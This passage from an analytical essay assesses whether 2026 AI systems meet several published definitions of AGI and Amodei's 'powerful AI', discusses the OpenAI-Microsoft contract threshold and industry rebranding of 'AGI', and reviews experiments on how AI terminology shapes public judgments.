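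- Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025.
- OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%.
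- For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

These results come from several different systems, so combining them makes AI look somewhat more capable than any one system was.

Current AI does not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring "economically valuable work", and Fable 5.2 matched the professional on fewer than half the projects, while the Charter's definition requires AI to *outperform* people at most work. The index also omits physical jobs and most of what makes up a permanent job, such as working with colleagues for years. Including price would help AI, because the index judges only quality and a client might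 accept slightly worse work for a fraction of the cost. "Highly autonomous" is harder to assess because OpenAI gave no threshold for it, but an agent that fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks probably doesn't qualify. The Riemann proof has little bearing on this definition, since very few people prove theorems for a living.

The proof matters more under *Levels of AGI*, where it is evidence of superhuman performance in mathematics, though the model had a person's guidance. On breadth, the score of 41.3% is closer to "Competent" than it sounds, because one professional's work would be at least as good as an equally skilled professional's only about half the time. Fable 5.2 is a little short of the median on these projects if its successes are spread evenly, but competent at only a minority of tasks if it excels at some kinds of project and fails at the rest. The overall score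 can't distinguish these cases and covers only freelance work, so the verdict is "not shown" rather than "no".

Epoch AI's test is evidence that these two models fall short of AGI as Hassabis defines it, because people invent training methods and the models could not match one. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it. The Riemann proof is evidence in favor of AGI by his definition, though proving a known conjecture is different from thinking of a new theory, which the Einstein Test requires.

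None of the four results shows whether Legg's minimal AGI exists, because they all concern work that takes expertise. Most people could not prove the Riemann hypothesis or invent a training method either. To find out, testers would have to look for ordinary tasks the system gets wrong. Legg's forecast implies he thinks minimal AGI has not arrived.

The ten-ability score is also undecided. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise the mathematics score. GPT-5's biggest gap was in storing new long-term memories, which none of these results measures directly. Transformative AI is undecided too, because the definition depends on what a system is *capable* of causing. The absence of a new industrial revolution by autumn 2026 doesn't prove the systems couldn't start one.

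These systems more clearly fall short of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Mathematics is one of the fields he lists, and the proof goes a long way towards meeting that part of the definition. But a system must be more capable than a Nobel laureate in *most* relevant fields, and Epoch AI's result suggests that the models it tested were well short of that in AI research. It must also complete tasks that take days or weeks, and OpenAI's agents failed more than half of those that take an afternoon. A system more skilled than the most capable humans at everything a remote worker does would score far above 41.3%. The condition that the system has no body is met. The four results don't cover speed, the number of copies or how well the copies cooperate, but this doesn't change the conclusion, since a system must have all six properties.

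Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" is therefore stricter than most others, but not more precise. It is easy to judge that current systems don't qualify because they are still far from the bar. If a model outperformed Nobel laureates in five fields out of nine and finished most week-long tasks, people would have to argue about what "most relevant fields" means, just as they argue about "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* sets a much lower bar but is more precise, because it has a list of tests and a pass mark.

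Amodei's definition is not stricter in every respect. A system could outdo Nobel laureates in most fields and run as millions of fast copies, yet fail Hassabis's definition because it lacked one ordinary human ability. It could also fail the Charter's because it could not do physical work such as construction. Forrester, a consultancy, uses a much looser definition than any of these. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), it announced that GPT-6 Astra met its definition of "competent AGI", which requires AI to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Such a system would fail the Charter's definition because it needs supervision, and *Levels of AGI* would classify it as narrow.

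### Why a contract needs a firmer line

A contract needs a threshold that lets the parties settle whether it has been met, even when they want different answers. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could stop sharing new revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a reason to want a late one. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, though this doesn't make the definition false. It is even less suitable when the author also decides whether the definition is met.

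The companies tried two ways to decide whether AGI had been reached, a profit test and a panel. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but the reported test concerned the *ability* to generate $100 billion, which someone would have had to estimate before the money came in. A panel can settle a dispute even when the definition is vague, provided both sides accept its ruling. The companies eventually chose fixed dates and a cap on payments, which anyone can check and which don't depend on how capable AI is.

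Amodei's essay only has to convey what level of AI he has in mind. It doesn't have to settle a dispute of this kind, because no reader loses money by drawing the line in a slightly different place. His definition is what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an "explication", a more exact concept that replaces a defective everyday one for a particular purpose. Amodei was making a forecast about biology that already allows for several years either way, so an error of a few months in the starting date matters little, whereas the same error could have shifted a large amount of revenue between OpenAI and Microsoft.

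## Marketing or clarification: how commentators read the choice

In 2025 several of Amodei's rivals also stopped talking about AGI, and journalists began to treat "powerful AI" as one new brand name among many. In *It's the great AGI rebrand* (The Verge, December 2025), Hayden Field argues that the biggest AI companies have replaced "AGI" with phrases of their own that "still mean, essentially, the same thing".

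| Company | Term | In use by | How the company describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | October 2024 | Six properties, including being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | July 2025 | AI that helps each person achieve their own goals |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | July 2025 | Very advanced AI that serves people and doesn't have unlimited autonomy |
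| Amazon | Useful general intelligence | December 2025 | Practical AI that makes people smarter and more productive |

The names used by Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are reassuring because they suggest that the AI will be on people's side, while "powerful AI" indicates only how strong the AI is. Field noticed this difference and wrote that Anthropic "has no interest in seeming down-to-earth".

Field gives several reasons for the renaming. AGI had become harder to define as AI improved, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made the word risky to use. The public had also come to associate AGI with catastrophe, so companies found "less-loaded terminology" easier to market. The contract can't explain Anthropic's choice, since Anthropic wasn't a party to it. The last reason also fits Anthropic poorly, because a company that wanted to calm the public would be unlikely to promise a country of geniuses.

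Siegler had made a similar complaint about OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in *The Endless Rebranding of AI* (July 2025), which never mentions Anthropic. He concludes that without "actual, concrete definitions" the terms are "all just marketing anyway". Amodei does fairly well by that standard, since he published a definition along with the name.

Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* gives a less flattering explanation, that companies dropped the term because large language models can't reach AGI. Many researchers had similar doubts. AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 of them, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But Gizmodo's only evidence about Anthropic is that Dario Amodei disliked the term and Daniela Amodei called it outdated. If Anthropic had secretly given up on AGI, it would have been strange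 for its chief executive to announce a more demanding target and say that it might be met by 2026.

AI Now Institute makes a broader criticism. It argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into chips and data centers and gives governments an excuse to ignore the harms of existing AI. The argument draws on *AI Generated Business* (2024), Brian Merchant's report for the institute, which focuses on OpenAI. The institute groups Amodei's "geniuses" image with other companies' talk of AGI and doesn't discuss his objection to the word.

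This omission barely weakens the argument, because if investors pay for the promise of an immensely capable machine soon, they will pay for it under any name. Amodei has a better answer to another part of the criticism, that AGI's promoters never explain how it would solve the problems they mention. He spent much of his essay explaining how AI could speed up biology and what would slow it down.

### Whether "about-face" fits Anthropic

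Field calls the new vocabulary "a sharp about-face for all of these companies", which is a fair description of OpenAI and Meta. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but in August he called AGI "not a super useful term". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also talked about building general intelligence in January, but had switched to "personal superintelligence" by July.

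Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, described a general retreat from the term "AGI" in August 2025. She attributed it largely to the disappointing launch of GPT-5 earlier that month, after years of talk had raised expectations too high. Amodei had published his objection to the term ten months before the launch, so he can't have been reacting to it. He was still using "powerful AI" in January 2026.

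Anthropic has been inconsistent, however. Amodei used "AGI" in interviews both before and after he objected to the term, and Goldman reported that Anthropic executives still called themselves "AGI-pilled". People in the industry disagree about whether this slang means that AGI is imminent or only that models will keep improving. Anthropic's inconsistency isn't an about-face, because the company never quite embraced the term or dropped it. OpenAI, meanwhile, reversed its position again, and by September 2026 its president was welcoming journalists to "the AGI era".

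The dates show that Amodei wasn't following a fashion, but he could still have had a commercial motive, because a smaller company can stand out by disdaining the term its main rival favors. To establish one, a critic would need something like internal messages in which staff chose the phrase because it appealed to customers, or presentations in which the company promised investors "AGI" while avoiding the word in public.

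Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, accused Altman of playing down the term "AGI" in public to avoid regulation. He told Goldman that it was smarter for OpenAI "to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". Goldman's article includes no documents to support this, and none of the critics offers evidence of this kind about Anthropic. The accusation would also be hard to extend to Amodei, who by June 2026 was asking the government to test frontier models and block unsafe ones.

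The argument that a company chose a different name for its own advantage is more convincing for Microsoft. Siegler pointed out that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI, so work on "humanist superintelligence" might have given it a way back to the most advanced models. Nobody has identified a similarly specific advantage for Anthropic.

Amodei's stated reason may be impossible to separate from a commercial one. He said that the sci-fi associations of AGI put people off, and a company looking for customers has the same reason to avoid the term. In *The Anthropic CEO's Techno-Utopia* (2024), Jon Krohn, who hosts a data science podcast, noted that Amodei also gains from being optimistic, because optimism encourages Anthropic's investors and researchers. This incentive is a reason to be wary of his forecast, but he would have had it even if he had called the technology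 AGI.

### The case for a clearer term

In *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, the lawyer Ralph Losey welcomed the essay as "a breath of fresh air" and rejected the view of "cynics" that it was just a sales pitch to raise more money. He relies heavily on Amodei's character, describing him as a respected scientist and Altman as a salesman. A sincere scientist can still run a company that needs investors, so this is weak evidence against the cynics' view. Losey also saw little need for the new term. After listing the six properties, he refers to "Powerful AI, a/k/a an AGI".

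A better argument for the change is that a definition in the form of a list gives people something to disagree with. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, known for their scepticism about claims of rapid change from AI, criticize one part of Amodei's definition in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), though they accept in a footnote that he uses his term "to be more precise about his predictions".

Some commentators object that Amodei mixes capability with power. In their terms, capability is a property of the system itself, namely how well it can solve a given task, such as proving a theorem. Power is the ability to change the world, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Ordering materials and directing experiments over the internet are powers, since people could refuse to give any system that access.

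If Anthropic built a system with all six properties and then cut off its internet access, it would be just as intelligent as before. But taken literally, Amodei's definition would no longer count it as powerful AI, because it would lack an interface that a remote worker has. Amodei could fix this by requiring only that the system be *able* to use the interfaces if someone provided them. But his forecast depends on the system actually having them, because a system that can't get anyone to run an experiment won't speed up biology very much.

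Kapoor and Narayanan also have a larger disagreement with Amodei, about how soon AI's effects will follow its arrival. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could mistake an explosion and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither feature. Businesses and public institutions took decades to adapt to electricity and computers, and they think AI will spread through the economy at a similar pace. They agree with Amodei that no line separates AGI from what came before, but their argument counts against his idea of counting 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. Their claim is about how quickly people can put new abilities to use, so the large gains in AI's capabilities since they wrote don't refute it.

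This exchange was possible because Amodei had written down what he meant, and it didn't require a new name. Krohn made this point within weeks of the essay, saying that he likes the term AGI when it is well defined and that he thinks Google DeepMind defines it well. Fridman's observation that people are stuck with the word also supports this view. If everyone will go on saying "AGI", a good definition of it will reach more people than a good definition of another term. A separate name for each company's goal also makes the goals harder to compare, and Field was already joking about "PSI, HSI, UGI, and PI".

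However, keeping the term "AGI" would have drawn Amodei into the dispute over its meaning, and many readers would have assumed the meaning they already knew and skipped his list of properties.

The older term, "AGI", has the advantage of referring to generality. The writer Robin Sloan relies on this in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026), where he argues that "generality has been achieved" and that people can move on to new questions. He adds that nobody will ever know exactly when it happened. Amodei thinks the term encourages belief in a visible threshold, but Sloan uses it without holding that belief.

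Another objection is that the name "powerful AI" understates an enormous claim. The chatbots of 2024 were already powerful in the ordinary sense of the word. Someone who hears only that powerful AI could arrive in 2026 might agree without much thought, whereas a forecast of superintelligence by 2026 would meet more resistance. Informed readers disagree about how large the claim is, since Losey equates powerful AI with AGI and Zvi equates it with superintelligence. Amodei can reply that he defined the term near the start of his essay and summarized the definition with a slogan that makes its scale clear. The objection applies better to headlines and interviews that use the name alone.

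### Whether names change judgments

Several experiments have tested whether people judge technology differently when its name or description changes. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two, both with mostly British participants. In the first, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms for a system, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", without further description. They rated what the term brought to mind, then judged whether the system would be better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, including predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness.

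The term used for the system accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar it seemed to people and 18% of the variation in how competent it seemed. People thought "artificial intelligence" more capable than an "algorithm" or an "automated system", and less controllable than a "computer program". But the term made no significant difference to whether they expected the system to outperform a human, which is the judgment closest to the dispute over AGI. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans may have hidden an effect by leading people to treat every term as "not a human".

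In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision that affected a worker called Chris. A system either assigned him to check a machine part in a factory or evaluated his performance from recordings of his customer calls. Some participants read the same story with a human manager in place of the system. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" and thought its decisions fairer. The effect of a name could depend on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" received the best ratings of any system for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning him work.

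In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, Candrian and Scherer (2023) found across three studies that people reacted better to a system's mistake when they thought of it as AI rather than as an algorithmic system, apparently because they expected AI to learn from the mistake. The descriptions of the systems differed along with the terms, so the effect can't be attributed to the label alone. Candrian and Scherer also cite a finding that startups identified as AI companies raise 15% to 50% more per funding round than other technology startups. Investors may be paying for the label, for real differences between the companies, or for both.

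Other researchers have varied the wording of a description while keeping its subject the same. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) reports a study in which 954 people read about fictitious products in either humanlike or mechanical language. Overall, they were no more likely to trust the humanlike versions than the mechanical ones.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts. They had people in the United States read seven or eight pages, surveyed them before and after, and kept the 815 who passed a comprehension test. Most participants read about language models or recommendation systems, either in humanlike wording, such as references to how models "think", or in wording that referred to the mechanisms instead. The humanlike wording had little or no immediate effect on people's views about losing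 control of AI, its impact on jobs, or whether it was good for society. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially. Hou and colleagues caution that wording might still matter after years of exposure, which a single session can't test.

Together, the experiments suggest that a name matters most when people have little other information. None of them compares "AGI" with "powerful AI". Researchers could do so by showing some people only one of the two names and others the name with Amodei's six properties. The results so far give some reason to expect that the choice of name would make more difference when the name appears alone. If so, it would affect readers of Amodei's essay less than the many more people who see the phrase in a headline.

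The US government has since made a much bigger change of vocabulary. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?*. Rules that rely on the definition still cover the same systems. The order could still affect how people think about those systems, because "Super Intelligence" sounds even grander than "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues warned that people can choose terms strategically, for instance by calling a system "artificial intelligence" to make it sound complex and novel.

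The order also reuses the word "superintelligence," which usually meant AI far more capable than any human. The administration applies its version of the word to all AI, including software that recommends films. A federal official who wants to warn about machines that far exceed human ability will now have to describe them, because the usual name no longer distinguishes them from other AI.
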